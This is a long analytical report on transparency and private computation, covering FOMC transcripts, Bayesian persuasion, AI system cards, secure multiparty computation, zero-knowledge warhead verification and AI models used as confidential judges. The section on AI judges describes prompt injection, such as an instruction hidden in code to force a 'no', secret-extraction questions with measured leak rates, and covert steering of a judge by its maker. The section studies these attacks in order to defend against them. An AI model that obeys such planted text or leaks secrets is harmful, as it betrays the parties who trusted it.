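Most negotiators represent people who aren't in the room and can't be sure whose side the negotiator is on. David Stasavage modelled this problem in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In public talks, a negotiator can show loyalty by taking a hard line, so even one who privately thinks an offer is fair has a reason to reject it. If both sides do this, the talks may fail. In private talks, constituents see only the result, so taking a hard line doesn't show them loyalty, but it is also harder for them to notice if their negotiator acts against their interests.

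Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's actions and observing their results. Suppose it rains on 60% of days. Good forecasters are always right, bad ones guess at random, and a client thinks his forecaster is equally likely to be either. A good forecaster predicts rain 60% of the time and a bad one 50%. If the client hears the forecast but never learns the actual weather, a forecast of rain makes him 55% sure that the forecaster is good, while a forecast of dry weather makes him only 44% sure. A forecaster who expects a dry day then has a reason to predict rain. If the client instead judges her only by whether her forecasts come true, she does best to report the weather she expects.

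The clearest evidence on how being watched affects deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same for future meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

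Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used this accident as a natural experiment. They analyzed the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, with a program that sorts speech into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. After the change, members interacted less, followed scripts more and quoted more numbers. Because the economy was also changing, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that transparency was the cause. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers still have more of a reputation to make.

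The results differed between the two main parts of a meeting. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, newcomers used more figures and covered more topics. This suggests that they prepared more, which economists call the discipline effect. In the discussion of interest rate policy, where Greenspan spoke first and the others reacted, newcomers spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

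To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether members later took up topics that another member had raised. Newcomers gained influence, particularly over Greenspan, so the authors conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. The measure can't show whether the committee chose better interest rates, and the comparison with experienced members can't detect a change that affected everybody equally.

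These were also colleagues working towards the same goals, and no one read their words until five years later. Rival negotiators on live television have far more reason to perform, and they need to make concessions more than they need to prepare better. For them, the loss of give-and-take probably matters more than the extra preparation.

Publishing what people say in meetings may lead them to talk privately instead. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor before the committee's meetings and explain which way he was leaning. To check whether such private conversations explained their results, Hansen and colleagues looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who mostly work far from Washington, and found that the results became stronger.

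### When the other side knows your lowest price

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for some goods, the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer can make one final offer. If he doesn't know her lowest price, his best offer is 50. She accepts half the time, so he gains 25 on average and she gains 12.5. The other half of the time they miss a sale that would have benefited both.

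If the buyer can see the seller's lowest price, he offers exactly that. Every sale then goes through, including the half that would fail if her price were secret, but he gains 50 on average and she gains nothing. But suppose she has to spend 5 on bringing her goods to market before she learns what else she could get for them. She will come if her price is secret, because she can expect to end up 7.5 ahead, but she will stay at home if the buyer can see it, and then there are no sales.

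She loses out because he both knows her price and makes the final offer. If a rule made them split the gain equally, they could both reveal their prices and each would gain 25 on average, leaving him no worse off than under secrecy and her twice as well off. Getting people to report their prices honestly is a separate problem.

States have the same reason to be secretive. Thomas Schelling identified a tension between the gains a deal brings both sides and each side's wish for the best terms, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. A government that proves how badly it needs a treaty shows its rival how much it can demand. The evidence here comes more from everyday practice than from experiments. Sellers at auction often keep their reserve prices secret, and an estate agent who tells a buyer the seller's lowest price normally breaks his duty to the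 seller.

### News that makes insurance impossible

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that information can leave everyone worse off even if nobody uses it to attack, posture or haggle. Two farmers would each normally harvest 100 sacks of grain, but they know that exactly one harvest will fail, with equal odds for each. Each values a harvest at the square root of its size, so each extra sack adds less value than the one before.

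- If they agree to pool the grain, each gets 50 for certain, worth √50, or about 7.07.
- If they don't pool, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing, worth (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5.

Both want to pool. Suppose that before they sign anything, a perfectly reliable forecaster announces whose harvest will fail. The lucky farmer can keep grain worth 10 to him, so he won't accept a share worth 7.07, and they don't pool. Without the announcement, each farmer could expect 7.07. If the announcement is coming, then before either knows whose harvest will fail, each can expect only 5, though the total harvest is still 100 sacks. A certain 25 sacks would also be worth 5, so the announcement harms each farmer as much as losing half of his 50 pooled sacks.

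This result, now known as the Hirshleifer effect, depends on the farmers having no use for the forecast except to back out of pooling. If the unlucky farmer could replant in time, and the replanted field yielded more than about 17 sacks, each farmer would expect more than 7.07 without pooling. If they had signed a binding agreement before the forecast, they could pool their harvests and still replant.

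Genetic tests create a version of this problem for insurance, because a person who already knows she will fall ill is no longer insuring against a risk. In 2008 the United States banned health insurers from using genetic test results to set premiums or refuse cover, but customers can still use their own results to decide whether to buy it.

Patell and Guest's point about uncertainty partly resembles the farmers' case. Two states that don't know which of them will lead in a technology both have a reason to promise to share its benefits. Once one is plainly ahead, it has less reason to make that promise.

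### Who sees, what they see, and when

Many agreements have depended on greater visibility. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START, the Open Skies Treaty and two other treaties with making competition between Russia and the West steadier and more predictable. Inspection can even benefit the party being inspected. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that the inspectors would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe think West Germany could accept inspections because its nuclear plants were separate from its other industries and its army, so inspectors would learn little about either.

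A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would in principle remove the trade-off, as Coe and Vaynman note, but both sides must trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep out spies. The presence of American agents on the UN inspection teams ruined this arrangement in Iraq. States can also monitor each other from a distance without a neutral party. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the United States demanded inspections, but signed a missile agreement in 1972 that they could check by satellite. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the fact that the missiles were by then in underground silos, which looked nothing like civilian space launch pads.

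The farmers and the forecaster's client show that what people see and when they see it also matter. The client gets honest advice if he watches results, and the farmers can safely hear any forecast once they have signed. Designers can show people only the one fact that a deal depends on, as the sensor at the missile plant did, and cryptographers have found ways to do this without trusted equipment.

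Limiting inspection and negotiating in private both have drawbacks, however. The end of inspections under the INF Treaty kept each side from learning more about the other's bases, but it also made it harder to check for cheating, as the 2014 dispute showed. Negotiators who talk in private and publish the result may find it easier to compromise, but also easier to agree at the expense of people who were not in the room.

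## Selective disclosure: persuading with verified facts

When people see only the one fact that a deal depends on, somebody has to pick that fact, and that person often profits from how others read it. A certificate can guarantee that a test result is genuine without showing whether other results exist. Early economic research nevertheless found that, under the right conditions, sellers who cannot lie end up hiding nothing.

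### How disclosure unravels

Suppose used electric cars are worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000 depending on battery condition, and each value is equally common. Only the dealer knows a car's condition. He can prove it with a free certificate or stay silent, but he can't lie. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth, so if all dealers stayed silent, every car would sell for the average of $25,000, and dealers with cars worth more than that would gain by certifying them.

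1. Dealers with $40,000 cars show their certificates. The remaining cars are worth $20,000 on average.
2. Dealers with $30,000 cars now do better by showing theirs, which lowers the average for silent dealers to $15,000.
3. Dealers with $20,000 cars follow. Buyers now know that a silent dealer has a $10,000 car.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that a seller who can prove his product's quality will disclose it, even if he is a monopolist who will never meet his customers again and so has the most reason to mislead them. In Grossman's example, a buyer can infer from a label promising "at least six" apples that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If quality is too hard to prove, a warranty can take the place of proof, since buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full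 coverage. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which data to report, provided that communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding. If she can't, he reports only the data that suit him.

If these conditions usually held, firms would have little reason to fight disclosure laws. Yet in 2000 the trade association for American hospitals opposed a proposal to make hospitals report fatal and other serious medical errors.

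### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure may cost money. If a certificate costs $6,000, a dealer with a $20,000 car would clear only $14,000 by buying one, so he stays silent and sells at $15,000, the average value of the two worst kinds of car. Levin, Peck and Ye give the example of drug makers, who often skip the expensive trials that would certify an approved drug for a new use.

Buyers may also not know whether a seller has any evidence. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose half of all dealers never had the battery tested. Dealers who know that their cars are worth $10,000 or $20,000 keep quiet, and a silent dealer's car is then worth about $21,700 on average. The dealer with the worst battery gets more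 than twice what his car is worth without saying anything false. Even if only one dealer in ten lacked a test, he would get about $14,600.

The argument also depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but not misreport it. A receiver guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps a 1.

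In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Those who expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of a hidden number unless they got repeated feedback about earlier rounds. The stakes were small, and people might think harder when buying a house. But everyone in the laboratory knew that the sender had the number, whereas house buyers often don't know whether the seller has a survey, and few people buy enough houses to learn from feedback.

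### A test designed to convict

Even someone who makes none of these mistakes can lose out if another person chooses what she learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

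The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does better with a test that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with a positive result is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it.

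| Out of 100 defendants | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A test that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best test | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, limits the prosecutor because the judge's beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it, as they do here (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). More generally, if a share p of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least t, with p below t, the highest possible conviction rate is p/t. The prosecutor reaches it with a test whose positive results raise the judge's belief to exactly t and whose negative results prove innocence.

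This takes some knowledge of the judge. If she secretly required a 51% probability of guilt, the same test would produce no convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If every convicted defendant was as likely guilty as innocent and every acquitted one was certainly innocent, 20% of defendants are guilty. If every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and every acquitted one was almost as likely guilty as innocent, nearly 70% are. A verified test can make skill at reading people more valuable, even though building the test takes no such skill.

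### Why the prosecutor wants his hands tied

The prosecutor's test persuades the judge only because she knows how he will use it. Suppose he could secretly run it up to three times and report only a positive result. An innocent defendant would then test positive at least once with probability 1 − (4/7)³, or about 81%. A judge who suspected this would put the chance of guilt after a positive report at about 35%, and would acquit. Requiring the prosecutor to report every result would restore her trust and so help him persuade her.

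Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much with this kind of commitment as under any other form of communication with the receiver. They also list settings where something close to it exists. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider randomised trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling anyone.

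The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender who can sometimes replace an official report with a message of his own choice, without the receiver knowing when. If the prosecutor could do this in up to three cases in seven, he could still get 60 convictions out of 100 by commissioning a more accurate test to offset the tampering. If he could do it more often, no positive report would convince the judge and he would get none. A sender may therefore find an evaluator he can sometimes overrule almost as useful as an independent one.

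### Whether this is manipulation

This report defines manipulation as influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, so the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge. The judge believes nothing false, reasons correctly from what she sees, and makes the choice that is best by her own standards. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same as she would with no test, so she is no worse off. Selective disclosure can even help the receiver. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) describes conditions under which both firms and the customers they target gain from it.

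The opposing view starts from the information the prosecutor kept from the judge. He could have run a test that settled every case, but he chose one that left her as error-prone as before, so all the gain from the test went to him, and 30 innocent people went to prison. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves write of a sender choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". El-Sayed and colleagues would probably class the test as rational persuasion, but they point out that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks important information, as when good arguments persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

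The first view is right about the judge in the model but much less convincing about real people. The judge knows that the test wrongly implicates 43% of innocent defendants. Someone who sees only a certified positive result will probably assume that the test is more accurate than that, and the certificate then helps to deceive her. The laboratory receivers were too trusting even in a much simpler game.

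### Who picks the test

Registering tests in advance and releasing all results make it harder to hide bad news. These measures address the car dealers' silence and the secret repetitions, but they don't reduce the prosecutor's advantage, because he already announces his test and reports every outcome. They would even help him if the judge had doubted his reports.

The remedy for a badly chosen test is to let the receiver choose it. The judge would pick the test that always reveals the truth, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. But she has to know which tests are possible, and somebody has to pay for them. If the prosecutor must keep control of the investigation, she could instead announce that she will convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%. His best test would then produce about 33 convictions, three of them of innocent people, and she would decide about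 97 cases in 100 correctly. But she would have to bind herself to this standard, because she would want to convict a defendant who was 60% likely to be guilty.

### Which safety tests AI developers publish

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and describe some of the results in "system cards", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as reports on the properties and risks of their AI systems. The company usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Readers seldom know what else it tried, so they are like the car buyers who can't tell whether a certificate exists.

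Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If a company ran ten independent versions on a model that had the ability, the chance that at least one would find nothing would be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Publishing only that result would be truthful, and a cryptographic proof that the company ran that version would not help readers much.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to hold results back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to publish relevant evaluations while minimising information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. Readers who find a gap in such a report therefore can't tell whether the omission protects the public or the company.

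Standardized reporting only partly addresses selective disclosure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format that brings together the published results for each model, but the format can't include unpublished results. The paper also warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for complete documentation as evidence of good testing, even though a thorough description of a weak test would score well.

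*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of outside access to a company's internal testing. At the lowest level, the company describes its internal tests, including any conflicting results. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, which evaluators could use to spot faulty methods or misleading results. Because transcripts may contain hazardous details, companies could redact whatever isn't central to the results, or show the riskiest reports only to a restricted group.

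*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers evaluators who work inside the company, and compares several rules for what they publish.

- If they publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't judge the review and puts no pressure on the company to fix what it finds.
- If they announce only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, outsiders at least know that findings exist. They could read silence as bad news if companies were free to publish the findings and good ones usually did. If every company kept its findings private by rule, silence would tell them nothing.
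- A standard rating would let readers compare companies, provided that the reviews covered similar ground.
- The evaluators could also write a public report themselves. The company would have limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, and the evaluators would have the last word on the text.

The last rule stops a company from editing out bad news, but the company can still keep much of the prosecutor's advantage by choosing which models evaluators may examine and for which dangers. Evaluators could reduce that advantage by choosing the tests themselves and by listing in their report any tests they asked to run but couldn't.

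## Private computation: proving or computing without revealing

A seller who wants to know whether a buyer can meet her lowest price, without telling him what it is, has traditionally needed a go-between they both trust. Three techniques can replace the go-between. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area on a chip, can process secrets from several parties. The security of the first two depends mainly on mathematics, while the third requires trust in the company that made the chip.

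### Adding up numbers that nobody shows

Suppose three banks, A, B and C, lost 120, 300 and 250 thousand dollars to fraud last year. They want to know the total without showing each other their own figures. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so that 1,670 becomes 670. Each bank splits its figure into three shares by picking two random numbers from 0 to 999 and a third that makes all three add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks.

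| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure (120) | 417 | 868 | 835 |
| B's figure (300) | 902 | 55 | 343 |
| C's figure (250) | 238 | 671 | 341 |
| **Sum each bank announces** | 557 | 594 | 519 |

The announced sums add up to 1,670, so the total loss is 670. This works only if the true total is below 1,000, and real systems use a much larger range.

Bank A holds one share of B's figure, 902, but would have been just as likely to receive 902 if B had lost nothing. A and C together hold two of B's three shares and still can't work out its figure, because the third share could be anything. Once they know the total, however, they can subtract their own losses from 670 and get B's 300, and no protocol that reveals the total can prevent this.

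Multiplying shared numbers requires the parties to exchange extra messages. By the late 1980s cryptographers had shown that addition and multiplication on shares are enough, in principle, to compute any function privately, but the first general protocols were too slow to be useful.

### Finding out whether two limits overlap

Suppose the seller will accept 40 or more, the buyer will pay up to 60, and prices go up in steps of 10 from 10 to 100.

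1. The seller prepares ten locked boxes, one for each price. She puts "yes" in every box whose price she would accept and "no" in the rest.
2. The buyer, out of her sight, opens the box marked 60. The other nine destroy their contents unread.
3. He finds "yes" and tells her.

Because a deal is possible, he now knows that her limit is 60 or less, and she knows that his is 40 or more, but neither learns anything else. The digital version of the boxes is oblivious transfer, which lets someone receive one of several messages without reading the others or revealing to the sender which one they received. With thousands of possible prices, the parties instead write their limits in binary and look for the first digit where the limits differ, which takes 12 digits for 4,000 prices.

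The buyer and seller still have to settle on a price. If the program proposes the midpoint, 50, the buyer can double it, subtract his own limit of 60 and get the seller's limit of 40. Repeating the test also leaks information. If the seller's limit could be any of ten values, a buyer could find it exactly by running the test four times with different numbers. The method also gives neither side a reason to enter a true limit. The buyer could lower the midpoint to 45 by claiming that he would pay only 50.

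### Sugar beet in Denmark and wages in Boston

Danish farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, the farmers needed a national market to trade these contracts. Danisco could not run the market, because a farmer's bid showed how productive he was and Danisco might use that when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the market would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data.

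*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes a solution in which Danisco, the growers' association and a research project acted together as the auctioneer. Bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices, and their computers split these quantities into encrypted shares for the auctioneer's three servers. The servers added up the shares to get hidden totals for supply and demand at each price. They then compared the two totals at the middle price, moved to the half of the price range where supply and demand had to balance, and repeated this until they found the balancing price, which took twelve comparisons. The servers could safely publish the result of each comparison because anyone could infer it from the final price.

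On 14 January 2008 the system, running on three laptops, handled bids from 1,229 farmers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. Almost 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to keep their bids confidential. The survey doesn't show whether farmers would have bid differently without the secrecy, and the people who reported on the system also built it. But Danisco and the growers were satisfied enough to run the auction again.

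The shares on any one server revealed nothing about the bids, but anyone who combined the shares from two servers could have read them all. The bids were therefore safe as long as Danisco, the growers and the researchers didn't conspire, which their opposing interests made less likely. The system also relied on all three following the protocol and had no protection against bidders who tampered with the software. Bogetoft and colleagues judged these risks small in this case and described protocols that guard against cheating bidders.

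Employers in Boston have used the same technique to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. They enter payroll figures into a platform that splits them into pieces and masks the pieces with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The first round covered more than 112,000 employees, about 11% of the area's workforce, Banker & Tradesman reported. Women earned $78,954 a year on average and men $103,155, a gap of 23 cents on the dollar. The gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Employers volunteer for the study, so part of the fall may reflect changes in which firms took part. The cryptography can't show whether that happened, or whether a firm entered its real payroll. But it let firms pool figures that most of them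 would not have published.

### Proving a fact and nothing else

Nina has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Omar is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. She can convince him without telling him which is which.

1. Omar holds one ball in each hand and shows them to her.
2. He puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin in his head, and either swaps the balls or doesn't.
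3. He shows them again, and Nina says whether he swapped them.

If the balls looked the same to her, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing right in all n rounds is (1/2)^n, or about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty.

Omar learns nothing else, because he knows the right answer before Nina gives it. He could have written a convincing record of the whole game without her. For the same reason, a video of the game wouldn't persuade a third person, who would suspect that the two had agreed on the swaps beforehand. Nina proves only that she can tell the balls apart. If one ball had a scratch that Omar had missed, she would pass even if both were red.

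The method extends to other claims. Suppose Nina says that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round she shuffles the three colours at random, paints the map and covers every country. Omar picks a border at random, and she uncovers the two countries on either side. If her colouring is valid, he sees two different colours chosen at random, so he learns nothing about the rest of the map. If it isn't, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 20 borders, he has at least a one in 20 chance of catching her in each round, and after 300 rounds her chance of escaping detection is at most 0.95^300, or about one in five million.

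Map-colouring matters because mathematicians can translate any claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly into this kind of problem. Modern systems use more efficient translations. They also replace Omar's random choices with numbers that a hash function derives from the proof itself, so anyone can check the proof later without talking to Nina.

Someone who shows a driver's licence to prove she is old enough to enter a bar also reveals her name, address and date of birth. If the licensing office signed her details digitally, she could prove only that she holds its valid signature on a birth date before the cutoff, though the bar would still have to trust the office.

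Japan could not have used such a proof in 1904 to show Russia its strength without revealing its plan, because nobody had signed data from which a computer could have checked that Japan's army would do well.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors may one day need to confirm that a state has handed over a real nuclear warhead for dismantling, without seeing the warhead's design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, proposes a physical form of zero-knowledge proof for this. The inspectors first need a reference warhead they accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The state then has to show that the object it handed over matches the reference.

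1. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a panel of detectors, which count them. Some parts block more neutrons than others, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design.
2. Before the test, the state secretly gives each detector a starting count that cancels this picture. Where a genuine warhead would let through 3,000 neutrons, the detector starts at 2,000. Where it would let through 1,200, the detector starts at 3,800.
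3. After a genuine warhead has been in the beam, every detector shows about 5,000, give or take random variation of around 70. The picture is blank.
4. If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons through at the first spot, that detector shows 5,500, and the inspectors know that something is wrong.

The state could try to cheat by giving the detectors starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. If the sets differ, there is an even chance that the inspectors use each set on the wrong object, and the pictures then won't be blank. Five repetitions reduce a cheating state's chance of success to one in 32.

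Inspectors never measure the secret, so no computer holds it for a spy to steal. The 2014 paper tested the method only in calculations, which showed that it could detect material removed from a test object. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the principle in a laboratory with aluminium and steel cubes. The method shows only that an object matches a reference, so if the reference is a fake, matching fakes can pass too.

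### Sealed chips, and the cost of checking AI

A trusted execution environment keeps code and data in encrypted memory that the computer's owner and operating system should not be able to read. Before anyone sends it a secret, the chip has to show what code it is running, a step called remote attestation.

1. The user sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of the code in its sealed area.
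3. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that stays inside the hardware.
4. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the hash with that of the code she expects. The random number shows that the chip has not just replayed an old reply.
5. She then sends her data in encrypted form, which only the sealed area can decrypt.

Attestation identifies the code a chip is running but doesn't show that the code is free of flaws or back doors.

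Sealed chips can run AI models privately with far less overhead than cryptography. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which running a model inside a sealed chip adds less than 7% overhead. By contrast, it reports that earlier cryptographic systems took five to eight minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) to run LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, while keeping the data hidden. At that speed, a 500-token answer, about a page of text, would take two to three days.

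Proving afterwards that a known model produced a given output is a different task, and it also takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to produce a zero-knowledge proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes and hid the weights. A company could use such a proof to show a regulator that it answered a test question with the model it declared, without handing over the model. The proof would not show that the answer was correct. Proving a whole training run would take vastly more computation, so Shavit's idea of repeating a few random stretches of training on a trusted cluster remains more practical.

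### AI models that read secrets and return a verdict

These proofs need a question that a computer can check exactly, but many agreements depend on vaguer ones, such as whether a company is careless with its customers' data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim as a system that enforces agreed limits on who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals whether a bag is safe and reveals nothing else about its contents. An AI model might similarly answer an agreed question about a set of documents without revealing anything else in them.

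*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the parties agree in advance on a model, its exact instructions, and the inputs and outputs it may have. The model runs in a sealed environment and must keep no memory of what it read. In one example, a regulator suspects that a business stores personal data insecurely, but the business doesn't want to expose its code. The model reads the code and may answer only "yes" or "no".

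A single yes-or-no answer can't reveal much, but twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one item among a million. The parties therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

Inventors have a similar problem, because investors won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent and the two bargain. If they agree, the system releases the idea and the payment together. If either agent walks away, the system deletes everything. Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. The model splits the gain of 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 and both end up 30 better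 off. Without the sealed environment, the inventor discloses nothing and they lose that 60.

A more ambitious design is a confidential AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions, and one of them gives the auditor access to its records. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing, then tells both sides its conclusions and how far it trusts the access it got. The operator then deletes the data. Rival AI developers or governments might accept such an auditor where they would refuse human inspectors, but it would have to be extremely reliable. A dishonest party could also show the auditor a complete set of invented records, much as the SS staged Theresienstadt for a visiting Red Cross delegate.

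### Why an AI judge brings back the dangers of social skill

Unlike the three banks' addition, an AI judge reads language and weighs arguments, so people can try to mislead it in the ways they mislead each other. The regulated business in Shumailov and colleagues' example could fill its code with reassuring comments or hide an instruction to answer "no". An inventor could write a description designed to make the investor's agent overrate the invention.

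Such attacks work on unprotected models. Duddu and He gave private documents to three open models running inside sealed hardware, which kept outsiders from reading its memory. They then asked the models questions designed to extract the secrets. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of the outputs reproduced secrets word for word.

Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist hostile questions and added a second AI model that checked each answer and had leaks rewritten. This reduced leakage to at most 4% of outputs, and to at most 5% for questions that sought the secrets indirectly. But they gave the system a list of what counted as secret, which real users would have to draw up themselves. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to screen answers for paraphrased leaks and to judge afterwards whether any remained, so a paraphrase it failed to recognise could have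 been missed both times. Even a 4% leakage rate may be far too high for an important secret, since a single leak is enough to expose it.

A judge can also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check three-colourings of small networks, a task that an ordinary program does perfectly. It was right 35% of the time and accepted only 14% of the correct colourings. They told the model that the colours were numbered from 1 to 3 but gave an example numbered from 0 to 2, which may explain some of the errors. The model was also weaker than those available in 2026. It was better at writing code to check a colouring, which suggests that when a question is precise enough, an AI should write the checking program and an ordinary computer should run it.

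Full attestation requires the parties to know the judge's model and code, so that they can recognise the hashes. But someone who has a copy of the judge can test texts on it in private until one fools it. Keeping the model secret prevents this, but makes it harder for the parties to know what they are trusting.

Bias is harder to detect than a leak. A hash can show that the agreed model ran, but not whether its maker trained it to favour certain companies or countries. A model given the worst terms each side would accept has the information a manipulative go-between would want. A maker, host or hacker who can steer it could tilt many deals at once without either party noticing. If rival governments relied on one such system for arms control, it would be a very valuable target.

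Building a good AI judge also develops the model's social skills. It has to notice evasions, infer what people really want and phrase proposals they will accept, and its maker can use those abilities elsewhere. AI judges therefore do much worse on the first of the three tests than secret sharing or zero-knowledge proofs, whose designers learn nothing about people by building them.

Some precautions limit the damage. Stephenson and colleagues give the investor's agent a fixed budget, which caps what an inventor can take by fooling it, and let the inventor's agent reject an offer that is too low. Several models from rival makers could judge the same case, and people could review the cases where the models disagree, though this would not catch an error that all the models share. The safest judges, like the bomb-sniffing dog and unlike a mediator, answer narrow questions with few possible answers.

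### False inputs and results that leak

All three techniques protect false data as well as true data. A firm in the Boston study could have entered made-up salaries, and the secrecy would have made the lie harder to spot. Digital signatures help when someone reliable has recorded the facts at the source. A bank could sign its customer's balance, and the customer could then prove that it exceeds a certain sum. Trask and colleagues call this input verification and consider it perhaps the most promising and least used of the available tools. It doesn't help when only the interested party records the facts.

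Nor does a zero-knowledge proof prevent selective disclosure, unless the parties settle the list of tests first and the proof covers all of them.

Exact results can reveal inputs, as with the banks. If only two hospitals report to a wage study, each can subtract its own payroll from the total and learn the other's. The main remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. It guarantees that including any one person's data makes a given result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that data, where ε is a number that the designers choose. With ε = 0.1, the result becomes at most about 10.5% more likely. The noise hardly matters in an average over 100,000 people. But hiding one of two hospitals would take noise about as large as a hospital's payroll, which would make the total useless.

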